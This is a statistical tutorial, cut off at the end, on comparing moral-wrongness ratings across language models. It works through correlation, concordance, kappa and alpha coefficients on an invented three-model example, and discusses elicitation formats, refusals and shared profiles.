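# Measuring agreement in moral judgements across language models

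## What a moral rating vector is and what a ranking leaves out

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers build these models in two phases, which Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of language models. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of books, articles and websites, and the result is a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, usually with a smaller set of human-written examples or people's feedback on its answers. Most publicly used models have gone through both phases, and either one could shape the answer when somebody asks whether an act is wrong.

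People already ask language models for moral judgements or leave moral choices to them. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar give the examples of healthcare chatbots that advise on treatment and software agents that make morally loaded choices for users. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, the researchers compared the model's judgements with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowdworkers or experts. A score based on this comparison shows how often a model matches the standard, but not which cases it misses. Two models that each match on 80% of the cases could miss the same 20% or have no misses in common.

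Comparing models case by case takes a little vocabulary. An item is one act, scenario or statement that a model has to judge. A model's rating vector is the ordered list of its ratings over all the items. Stack the vectors of several models and you have a rating matrix, with one row per model and one column per item. Here is an invented one, in which three models rate the wrongness of six acts from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10 (extremely wrong):

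| Model | Torture for fun | Robbing the poor | White lie | Eating meat | Breaking a small promise | Giving to charity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 8.5 | 5 | 7 | 5.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

A and B agree on four acts and swap ratings on the other two. A gives the white lie 2 and meat 6, while B gives the white lie 6 and meat 2. Both average 5, so an aggregate ranking (an ordering by a single summary score, here average severity) puts C first and ties A with B. Someone who saw only that ranking would take A and B for the closest pair, but C puts the six acts in the same order as A. Each of C's ratings is half of A's plus 4, so even giving to charity gets a 4. Whether C or B is more similar to A depends on whether level and spread should count, and the coefficients in the next section differ on this.

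### How an answer becomes a number

Elicitation is the combination of prompt, answer format and settings used to get a judgement from a model. It limits what a rating vector can contain, because some answer formats discard information that others keep.

The simplest format is to ask the model directly for a number. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, asked two small models to rate ten acts, including killing, cheating and breaking the law, from 0 to 100 and to reply with only the number. Each conversation began with some turns that conveyed the user's profession, then asked about a single act. Because a model normally samples its words from a probability distribution, the same question can produce different numbers, so they repeated every combination of model, profession and act 30 times. A cell in a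 rating matrix is often the average of such repeated ratings.

Of the 12,000 replies that Fourie and colleagues collected, 11,898 were clean numbers, 44 were hedged prose and 58 contained no usable rating. The hedges and refusals made up under 1% of the total, but they clustered on the more contestable acts, especially breaking the law, restricting freedom and depriving someone of pleasure. When a hedged reply did contain a clear number, it tended to be lower than the clean ratings in the same cell. Dropping the hedged replies would therefore make the models look sterner on the acts where comparing them is most informative.

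A yes-or-no verdict is easier to collect and coarser. If model A answers "wrong" to everything it would rate above 5, then torture, robbery and eating meat all come out the same. Repeating the question and recording the share of "yes" answers recovers some gradation, provided the answers vary at all. There is a second difficulty, which Huang (2026) takes apart in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*: a "yes" is at once a verdict, a particular word and (usually) the option printed first, and a single answer can't show which of these drew the model. Huang's remedy is to ask in pairs, e.g. whether the model approves of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposes it. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and $p_-$ the probability that it endorses the action when "no" is. The estimate of the model's stance is then

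$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1,$$

which runs from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favour). A model that says "yes" to everything has $p_+ = 1$ and $p_- = 0$, so $z = 0$, and the pull of the word drops out. Across twenty dilemmas and ten frontier models Huang also collected graded ratings, which moved much less between equivalent wordings than the yes-or-no answers of the worst-affected models did.

Both formats assume a model that answers questions. A base model may simply continue the text, and for such models researchers often read off probabilities instead. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, used sentence templates in which a topic, in a named country, is either "right" or "wrong", and calculated

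$$\Delta = \log p(\text{moral wording}) - \log p(\text{non-moral wording}).$$

Mohammadi and colleagues averaged $\Delta$ over five pairs of opposed terms and stretched the results to fill the range from −1 to +1. The stretching keeps the order and relative spacing of the scores but discards their original level. The template also affects the scores, because a sentence about what is right in a given country draws on what the model has learned about opinion there, which may differ from the verdict it would give if asked directly. For two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they had no access to the probabilities, so they asked for a number between −1 and +1. They rightly analysed those models separately, because a difference between a matrix row of stretched log-probabilities and a row of stated ratings may be a difference between the procedures.

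A model can also rank all the items at once. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), twelve models ranked 140 moral statements from highest to lowest priority. A fixed rule then sorted each ranking into nine columns, with the top 8 statements scored +4, the next 12 scored +3, and so on through 28 statements at 0 down to 8 at −4. Human participants filled the same columns by hand. The format forces trade-offs, because a model can't declare everything important. But it also gives every vector the same mean, zero, and the same spread. Under such a rule, A and C from the table would have identical vectors, which would not show C's general severity.

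The last format asks for choices between two options at a time, over and over. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 described states of the world, asked which one the model would prefer, and swapped the order of the options to offset any habit of picking the first. From many such choices one can estimate a fitted utility, i.e. a number for each outcome that best accounts for the model's choices. The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to do this. It assigns each outcome $i$ a strength $s_i$ and sets the probability that the model picks $i$ over $j$ at

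$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. If the language model picks $i$ three times in four, that pair on its own implies a difference in strength of $\ln 3$, about 1.1. With many overlapping pairs, one set of strengths rarely matches every implied difference exactly, so the fitting procedure picks the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. The Thurstonian model, which Mazeika and colleagues used, instead treats each outcome's utility as a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, so the language model's choices can be consistent for some outcomes and erratic for others.

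The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding 5 to all of them changes no prediction. Fitted utilities therefore have no natural zero, and a model that finds every act slightly wrong can have the same utilities as one that finds every act appalling. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of acts. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten frontier models choose which of two people was morally better, with each person described by one of 229 acts. Each model judged about 1,700 of the 26,106 possible pairs. The scores depend on the assumption that one number per act can predict the judgements on the remaining pairs.

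### What a published ranking reports

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) turns such choices into rankings of people, companies and countries by how much each model favours them. The models shown are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3. The ranking of people uses four questions, including which person the model trusts more to do the right thing. Each model compares every pair once in each order, giving a brief reason and a pick.

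A Bradley-Terry fit then yields one strength per entity, and the Center for AI Safety converts it to the scale that chess players know as Elo:

$$\text{Elo} = 1500 + 400 \times \frac{s}{\ln 10}.$$

A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The fit excludes refusals and unreadable replies. When a model picks whichever name comes first, each name gets one win, which pulls the two scores together just as real indifference would. The dashboard's pair-by-pair files label both this kind of flip and a refusal as a "tie". So a middling score can come from consistently weak preferences, from a habit of picking the first option, or from strong favour in some pairs and strong disfavour in others. But the files also record the outcome in each order, so a reader can treat every pair as an item and check where two models disagree, which the single score per entity doesn't allow.

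How much information a single score loses varies from model to model. In *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Bradley-Terry rankings of values predicted choices outside the fitted data with 62.4% accuracy for OpenAI's o4-mini and 88.1% for Grok-4. Guessing would give 50%, so the ranking is a rather poor summary of o4-mini's choices.

Zhang and colleagues grouped their 229 acts by the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and averaged the Elo scores within each group. Authority had the highest average in eight of the ten models, and sanctity had the lowest in all ten. An act's score measures how good the person who did it looks, and the acts include wrongs as well as virtues. A group can therefore score high because the wrongs in it are mild, so the high average for authority doesn't show that these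 models give authority high weight.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for that second reading. The researchers asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Four of the five, on average, ranked physical harm first, disloyalty last, and offences against authority fifth or sixth out of seven.

Those four average orders were nearly identical and resembled the typical human order, but the individual sets of choices looked quite different. Wasson and colleagues gave each model twelve sets, covering six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, and tested each set for transitivity. Transitivity means that if a model treats x as worse than y and y as worse than z, it also treats x as worse than z. Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single order even under a loose test, in which the model has to favour the worse-ranked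 violation at least half the time. Eight passed when the threshold was nine times in ten. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average order matched none of the orders in the individual sets, so for at least three of the four models, the moral hierarchy they seem to share appears only after averaging. The models ran without step-by-step reasoning, and the choice probabilities came from the first word of the answer, so a model that deliberates might be more consistent.

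### Who needs the items

Someone choosing a model usually has a particular use in mind. For a recipe service, the column on eating meat matters a good deal and the column on torture hardly at all. A and B are 4 points apart on meat, and their equal means give the buyer no hint of it. (Whether a model's ratings predict its conduct is a separate question.)

An auditor tracking a model over time has a similar problem. If an update turned model A into model B, average severity would stay at 5 and a dashboard of averages would show no change, although two of six judgements had reversed. Summary scores more refined than a mean can also hide differences. Zheng and colleagues compared the overall structure of each model's priorities with that of a human sample and found that a favourable global score could coexist with distortions in particular regions of value. An auditor who has the matrix can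 at least identify the items whose ratings changed and see which cells are empty because the model refused.

Pooling several models' advice is where averages mislead most, I'd expect most users to assume the opposite.

Averaging A and B gives a mild rating of 4 to both the white lie and eating meat, though neither model gave either act a mild rating. Including B doesn't change the ratings for the other four acts, because A and B rated them the same.

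Gundlach (2026), in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, found a similar mixture in a small exploratory test, about two weeks' work, of questions about AI strategy and the long-term future. Models from different developers largely agreed on which causes deserve priority, but disagreed more sharply about human authority and how to enforce a pause in AI development. If that pattern holds up, a user who asks several models will get much the same opinion from each about which causes to prioritise, but a real split on the other two topics. Only the item-level answers will show where the models agree and where they split.

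## Correlation, absolute agreement and chance-corrected agreement

Reading two rows of a rating matrix side by side is the surest way to find where two models disagree, but it is impractical for fifty models and a thousand items. A similarity coefficient reduces each pair of rows to one number, and the choice of coefficient can change which pair is more similar. In the invented ratings, B is closer to A on some coefficients because only two of their ratings differ, while C is closer to A on others because their ratings put the items in the same order.

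### Correlation

Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the ratings that two models give to item $i$, with $n$ items and means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

A's deviations from its mean of 5 are 5, 4, −3, 1, −2 and −5, and their squares sum to 80. B has the same deviations with the −3 and the 1 swapped. The products of A's and B's deviations sum to 64, so $r = 64/80 = 0.80$. C's deviations are exactly half of A's, so $r = 40/\sqrt{80 \times 20} = 1.00$ for A and C.

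Adding a constant to all of a model's ratings, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change $r$. This helps when two sets of ratings use different scales. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) compared models' ratings of how positive a word is, from −3 to +3, with human scores from 0 to 1, and the scales needed no conversion. Pearson's $r$ also suits fitted utilities, which have no natural zero. It is a poor choice when severity matters, because A and C correlate at 1.00 even though C rates giving to charity 4 points higher than A does.

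Spearman's correlation is Pearson's $r$ calculated on ranks. When no ratings are tied, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Eating meat is third worst for A and fifth for B, and the white lie is the other way round, so $\sum d_i^2 = 8$ and $\rho = 1 - 48/210 = 0.77$. Kendall's correlation counts pairs of items instead:

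$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Six acts make fifteen pairs. A and B agree on which act is worse in 12 pairs and disagree in three (every pair among the white lie, meat and the small promise), so $\tau = (12 - 3)/15 = 0.60$. Kendall's $\tau$ is more direct to interpret because it is calculated from these counts, and its lower value doesn't indicate less agreement. For A and C, both rank correlations are 1.00.

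Rank correlation suits formats that yield only an order, and models that use their scale unevenly, such as one that scores every serious wrong between 9 and 10. However, it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) therefore reports both Pearson and Spearman correlations among seven models that scored the same texts. The average correlation between two models was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity, so a high correlation on one kind of rating is a poor guide to the correlation on another.

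### Level and spread

Two sets of ratings can correlate highly and still differ greatly on almost every item. *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (Ohio State University, 2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard's team compared two older OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Stretching the ratings towards both ends of the scale in this way hardly affects a correlation.

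Cosine similarity looks like a remedy, because it works on the raw ratings:

$$\cos = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum x_i^2 \, \sum y_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity gives 0.93 for A and B and 0.94 for A and C. Both values are high mostly because all the ratings are zero or above, so any two models' rating vectors point in broadly similar directions even when their judgements differ. The result also depends on where the scale puts its zero. If the scale is relabelled to run from −5 to +5, the same judgements give 0.80 for A and B and 0.77 for A and C, which reverses the order. Subtracting each model's own mean first turns cosine similarity into Pearson's $r$. Without that step, cosine similarity makes sense only where zero has a fixed meaning, as in Huang's stance score, which runs from always against to always in favour.

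The mean absolute difference, $\frac{1}{n}\sum |x_i - y_i|$, is measured in scale points. It is 1.33 for A and B and 2.00 for A and C. It is easy to interpret but has no built-in standard of comparison. Two models that rate everything between 4 and 6 will differ by little even if they order the acts in opposite ways. The mean can also hide large disagreements on a few acts. The 1.33 for A and B comes from two acts rated 4 points apart and four rated identically.

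Lin's concordance coefficient combines correlation with level and spread. With $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ for the variances and $s_{xy}$ for the covariance (all dividing by $n$), it is

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}.$$

A and B have equal means and equal variances, so $\rho_c = r = 0.80$. For A and C, $\rho_c = 13.33/(13.33 + 3.33 + 2.25) = 0.70$. C is closer to A than B is by Pearson's $r$, but further away by Lin's coefficient.

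*A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient* writes Lin's coefficient as $r$ multiplied by an accuracy factor, which measures how far the best-fitting line departs from the line of identical ratings. The factor in turn depends on two things, which *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* calls scale shift and location shift:

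$$\rho_c = r \times \frac{2}{v + 1/v + u^2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_x}{s_y}, \qquad u^2 = \frac{(\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}{s_x s_y}.$$

For A and C, $v = 2$ and $u^2 = 0.34$. Lowering all of C's ratings by 1.5 would remove the location shift and raise the coefficient to 0.80, the same as for A and B. The rest of the shortfall comes from C's narrow spread. Reporting $r$, $v$ and the difference in means along with $\rho_c$ shows why two models differ as well as how much. The forced sorting that Zheng and colleagues used gives every model the same mean and spread, so Lin's coefficient always equals Pearson's $r$.

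The intraclass correlation extends the idea to any number of models. It treats each rating as a sum of parts and calculates what share of the variance comes from the items. In the version that researchers label ICC(2,1),

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ reflects differences in the models' average severity, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ everything else. An analysis of variance estimates the three parts. For $k$ models it compares the mean squares for items, models and residual:

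$$\text{ICC} = \frac{M_{\text{item}} - M_{\text{rest}}}{M_{\text{item}} + (k-1) M_{\text{rest}} + k (M_{\text{model}} - M_{\text{rest}})/n}.$$

The mean squares for A and C are 18, 6.75 and 2, which gives $16/21.58 = 0.74$. A and B get 0.83, and all three models together get 0.74. A common variant leaves out the model term and measures only consistency. It gives 0.80 for both pairs, because C's narrower spread lowers it but C's higher level does not. If a paper reports "the ICC" without naming the version, readers can't tell which of these it measured.

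The choice between correlation and absolute agreement makes little difference when raters' scores have similar averages. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three people rated how positive 80 sentences were. Their pairwise Pearson correlations ranged from 0.94 to 0.97, and ICC(2,1), which measures absolute agreement, was 0.953.

### Whether level should count

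Language models often don't share a level. Kriegmair and Wulff had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, five times each, and split each rating into

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk},$$

i.e. the overall mean, what all models share about word $i$, the general offset of model $j$, that model's particular deviation on that word, and noise on repetition $k$. On average, the shared part made up 32.1% of the variance and the word-specific deviations 16.9%. The morality scale stood out for its large offsets. (It asked how far the model relates a word to morality or rules, which is a different matter from whether an act is wrong.)

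Kriegmair and Wulff call the offset a response bias, like a person's habit of ticking "agree". For wrongness ratings, this interpretation is an assumption, because a model that is stricter about everything would produce the same offset as one that tends to give high numbers. A single set of ratings cannot distinguish the two. Asking the same items on a reversed scale would help, since a model that tends to give high numbers would then appear lenient, while a stricter model would still appear strict.

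The right measure depends on the purpose of the comparison. Correlation is suitable for finding out whether two models have the same priorities. Absolute agreement matters when someone acts on the ratings. For example, a tool that flags every act rated above 5 will flag breaking a small promise if it uses C's ratings but not if it uses A's, whatever the correlation between them. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between human moral ratings and those of many current models on a 68-item set. These correlations don't show whether one of the models is a point or two harsher than another.

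### Agreement beyond chance

Verdicts need other tools. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two models give the same verdict, depends heavily on how often each verdict occurs. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two models would reach if each kept its own share of "wrong" verdicts but scattered them at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_k q_k.$$

Here $P_o$ is raw agreement, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of verdict $k$ in the two rows. (On questions with right answers, two accurate models will agree because they are accurate, which calls for a different baseline.)

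If ratings above 5 count as "wrong", the wrong acts are torture, robbery and meat for A; torture, robbery and the white lie for B; and torture, robbery, meat and the broken promise for C. A and B agree on four of the six acts, and A and C agree on five. Chance agreement is 0.5 for both pairs, so $\kappa$ is 0.33 for A and B and 0.67 for A and C.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

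$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

With two models and no missing ratings, $D_o$ is the average disagreement between their ratings of the same item. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the pooled set, regardless of model or item. The nominal form counts any two different values as a disagreement of 1. The interval form uses the squared difference, $(x - y)^2$, so a difference of 4 points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of 1.

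On the verdicts, nominal alpha is 0.39 for A and B and 0.69 for A and C, close to kappa. On the ratings, interval alpha is $1 - 5.33/29.09 = 0.82$ for A and B and $1 - 5.58/19.41 = 0.71$ for A and C. Applying nominal alpha to the ratings would be a mistake. It gives −0.02 for A and C, which order all the acts the same way but never give the same number. The effect is smaller in Krippendorff's own example, where four observers' ratings of twelve units give 0.74 in nominal form and 0.85 in interval form.

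Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* reviews the thresholds for good chance-corrected agreement. Computational linguists usually look for 0.8 and treat 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, whereas a scale popular in medicine calls anything above 0.6 "substantial". These conventions developed in studies where people were all supposed to apply the same coding instructions. Two language models have no common instructions, so an alpha of 0.5 between them may be an accurate measure of moral disagreement rather than a sign of careless work.

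### The kappa paradox

Suppose two models judge 100 acts and give the same verdict on 90 of them. Kappa can then take very different values:

| Set of acts | Both "wrong" | Only first "wrong" | Only second "wrong" | Both "not wrong" | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all wrong | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| Mostly wrong | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Balanced | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |

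In the top row each model answers "wrong" 95 times, so chance alone would produce $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ agreement, slightly more than the models reached. Nominal alpha is also −0.05. High agreement with a low chance-corrected score occurs in real studies too. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) report 98% agreement but a kappa of 0.00 between two human reviewers who checked the study's materials.

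Many statisticians consider this a defect. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports a growing number of complaints since 2013 about such results from both kappa and alpha. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared kappa with several other measures on tables that included the top two rows above, and preferred one that stays near raw agreement in such cases. They also object that kappa can rise when two raters' "yes" totals are further apart. At 60% agreement, kappa was 0.13 when the raters said "yes" to 60 and 70 cases out of 100, but 0.26 when they said "yes" to 60 and 30.

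Two replacements for kappa are common. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, is $2P_o - 1$, where $P_o$ is the observed agreement. Gwet's AC1 keeps kappa's formula but sets chance agreement at $2q(1 - q)$, where $q$ is the average share of "wrong" verdicts. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 because kappa starts to drop once one category passes about 60% of cases.

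Artstein and Poesio defend the low values. On their view, reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and when one category is very common, indiscriminate answers also produce high agreement. Let $\delta$ be the share of items that both raters put in the rare category, and let $\epsilon$ be half the share on which they disagree. If the two raters have the same totals, kappa reduces to

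$$\kappa = \frac{\delta}{\delta + \epsilon} - \frac{\epsilon}{1 - (\delta + \epsilon)}.$$

When both shares are small, the second term is also small, and kappa is roughly the probability that one rater confirms the other's rare verdict. That probability is one half in the middle row and zero in the top row. Kappa's defenders also respond to the complaint about diverging totals. They argue that a verdict shared by raters who lean in opposite directions deserves more trust than the same verdict from two raters who lean the same way.

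For comparing models, the defence of kappa is stronger than the criticism. If a program that always prints "wrong" replaces one of the models in the top row, raw agreement with the other model rises to 95%. The original 90% is therefore no evidence that the two models draw the line between right and wrong in the same place. PABAK and AC1, the proposed replacements for kappa, don't provide that evidence either. PABAK is 0.80 in all three rows because it is raw agreement on another scale. AC1 rises from 0.80 in the balanced row to 0.89 in the top row, where the acts least test the models' ability to tell right from wrong. But the critics are right that readers misread kappa. A value near zero in the top row doesn't show that the models disagree about morality, because each model called only five acts acceptable, too few to reveal much about where it draws the line.

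*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reports other measures alongside kappa. Two vets who examined dogs' left eyes agreed on 88% of them, but kappa was only 0.18. Rebalancing the data without changing the number of disagreements raised kappa to 0.77. Calculating agreement separately for each verdict shows why kappa was low despite high raw agreement. If $a$ and $d$ are the counts of shared "yes" and shared "no" verdicts, and $b$ and $c$ are the counts of the two kinds of disagreement, positive agreement is $2a/(2a + b + c)$ and negative agreement is $2d/(2d + b + c)$. For the original left-eye data, these were 94% and 22%. For the top row of the table above, they would be 95% and zero, which is more informative than any single coefficient. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a study of moralising language,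 also reports two measures for the same comparisons, with PABAK in the main text and a multi-rater kappa in an appendix.

### From ratings to verdicts

Cutting the invented ratings at 5 made C the closer match to A, although B is closer by interval alpha on the full ratings. The same ratings give a different result with the cut at 3.5. All six of C's ratings then count as condemnation, so its kappa with A falls from 0.67 to zero, while the kappa of A and B stays at 0.33. A cut also ignores how far apart ratings are, so a cut at 5 treats 6 and 10 as the same judgement but 5 and 5.5 as opposite ones.

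A coefficient that counts only exact matches gives no credit for near misses. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) compares human ratings of text with those of several models. Nominal alpha between human and model ranged from 0.35 to 0.42, but the ordinal form, which gives partial credit for close ratings, ranged from 0.49 to 0.60. Spearman correlations were 0.50 to 0.62, so humans and models often ranked the items alike without choosing the same rating.

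Giving too much credit for near misses is also misleading. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), five models rated the moral content of dilemmas on a five-point scale. The models were within one point of each other about 95% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.63. A model that always picks the middle of a five-point scale is within one point of three of the five possible answers. It is safer to collect graded ratings, calculate agreement on them, and convert them to verdicts only when verdicts are needed, reporting results for more than one cutoff.

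### Refusals, missing ratings and ties

Pearson's $r$, Lin's coefficient and kappa all need a rating from both models on every item, so researchers usually drop items that either model didn't rate. This is risky when refusals cluster on contestable acts, as hedges and refusals did in the ratings Fourie and colleagues collected. If B declined to rate the white lie and eating meat, its four remaining ratings would match A's exactly, and $r$ would rise from 0.80 to 1.00. Li and colleagues excluded refusals and malformed answers from their verdicts, which left between 762 and 847 of 847 dilemmas, depending on the condition. Losing up to a tenth of the dilemmas could matter a good deal if those were the hardest cases.

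Kriegmair and Wulff resubmitted refused items with an added explanation, such as a scientific context, before excluding any. This left under 3% of ratings missing on every scale. The recovered ratings come from a different prompt, so they need a separate label in the data.

Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated from an incomplete matrix, using every item that has at least two ratings. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* reports an alpha of 0.29 from a study in which each participant judged 24 of 30 driving scenarios. The researchers assigned those gaps at random, but alpha can't correct for gaps that occur because a model does not answer hard questions.

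A refusal should never be coded as a 0 or a midpoint, since both are moral judgements that the model didn't make. In studies of how models behave towards users, "declined" can serve as a third verdict in kappa or nominal alpha, so two models that refuse the same item count as agreeing. In studies of moral views, it is better to report refusals per model and per item, and to test how much they could change the result. If B refuses only to rate meat, for example, dropping the item gives $r = 0.92$, but filling the gap with each possible rating from 0 to 10 gives values from 0.71 to 0.92.

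Ties need a stated rule too. In Spearman's correlation, tied items share the average of their ranks, and one applies Pearson's formula to those ranks. For Kendall's, the version called tau-b corrects for pairs that a model ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{\text{same order} - \text{opposite order}}{\sqrt{(N - T_x)(N - T_y)}},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $T_x$ and $T_y$ count the pairs tied in each row. A rating that falls exactly on a cut is another sort of tie. C gives the white lie a 5, and if "5 or more" counted as wrong instead of "above 5", the kappa of A and C would drop from 0.67 to 0.33. In pairwise choices, a tie that comes from picking the first option both times should stay separate from a refusal, which the Center for AI Safety's dashboard files don't do.

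### Matching the coefficient to the question

The values below are for the invented ratings, with kappa calculated on verdicts cut above 5.

| Question | Coefficient | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the ratings rise and fall together? | Pearson | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Do the models put the acts in the same order? | Spearman | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| How often do they agree on which of two acts is worse? | Kendall | 0.60 | 1.00 |
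| How many points apart are they on average? | Mean absolute difference | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Could one model's ratings stand in for the other's? | Lin | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| How much of the variation comes from the acts? | Intraclass correlation, ICC(2,1) | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Do their verdicts match more often than chance would produce? | Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Do graded ratings agree when some are missing? | Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.82 | 0.71 |

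## Why easy items make almost all models look alike

Three of the six acts in the invented table are easy to judge. Almost anyone would put torture and robbing the poor near the top of the scale and giving to charity at the bottom, whatever they think about eating meat. The shared profile is this pattern of average ratings that nearly all models and people share. It can make two models' ratings correlate highly even if the models agree about nothing else.

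A and B correlate at 0.80 over all six acts. On the white lie, eating meat and the small promise alone, A's ratings are 2, 6 and 3 and B's are 6, 2 and 3, which gives $r = -7.33/8.67 = -0.85$. Adding charity back raises the correlation to 0.15, adding robbery raises it to 0.68, and adding torture brings it back to 0.80. In fact, A and B are as far apart as these numbers allow. No other way of distributing 2, 3 and 6 over the three middle acts would give B a lower correlation with A. (Three items are far too few for a serious estimate, so the −0.85 only serves to show what the 0.80 hides.)

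The same thing happens in larger sets. Suppose each model's rating of an item is the shared profile plus a deviation of its own, and that two models' deviations are unrelated. Their correlation is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \sigma^2_{\text{own}}}.$$

If the standard deviation across items is 4 points for the shared profile and 2 points for the deviations from it, $r = 16/20 = 0.80$. On a narrower set of items, where the shared profile's standard deviation is only 1 point, the same 2-point deviations give $r = 1/5 = 0.20$. The choice of items therefore has a large effect on $r$, and adding a few items about atrocities reliably raises it.

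Chance correction doesn't solve this, because the random raters behind kappa and alpha can't tell torture from charity. Any sensible model beats them.

### Subtracting the average

Personality psychologists have long faced a version of this problem. Two strangers' answers to a personality questionnaire tend to correlate, because most people describe themselves as more honest than cruel. In a 1955 analysis of how accurately people judge one another, Lee Cronbach pointed out that a judge can score well just by knowing what people are like on average. He distinguished this "stereotype accuracy" from differential accuracy, which is knowing how a particular person departs from the average on a particular trait, and from the effects of how high or low the judge rates people overall.

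Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, addressed the same overlap for similarity between whole profiles. The usual terms are normative and distinctive. As *A More Complete Picture of Personality* defines them, the normative component is the set of sample means and the distinctive component is one individual's deviations from those means. For moral ratings, this means calculating

$$d_{ij} = y_{ij} - \bar{y}_i,$$

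where $y_{ij}$ is model $j$'s rating of item $i$ and $\bar{y}_i$ is the average rating of that item, and then correlating the deviations of two models. In the decomposition that Kriegmair and Wulff used for word ratings, this removes the overall mean and the part that all models share. The correlation ignores each model's general offset, so only item-specific deviations and noise remain.

Psychologists still use the method. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a 2025 study of couples, subtracts the average score on each strategy for managing emotions before correlating the partners' scores. Without that step, partners could look alike just because both resemble the average person.

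In the invented table, the item means are 9.67, 8.83, 4.33, 5.00, 3.83 and 1.33. A's deviations are therefore 0.33, 0.17, −2.33, 1.00, −0.83 and −1.33. The last column below shows the result of first rescaling each model's ratings to the same mean and standard deviation.

| Pair | Raw correlation | After subtracting item means | After rescaling, then subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | −0.59 | −1.00 |
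| A and C | 1.00 | −0.22 | 1.00 |
| B and C | 0.80 | −0.66 | −1.00 |

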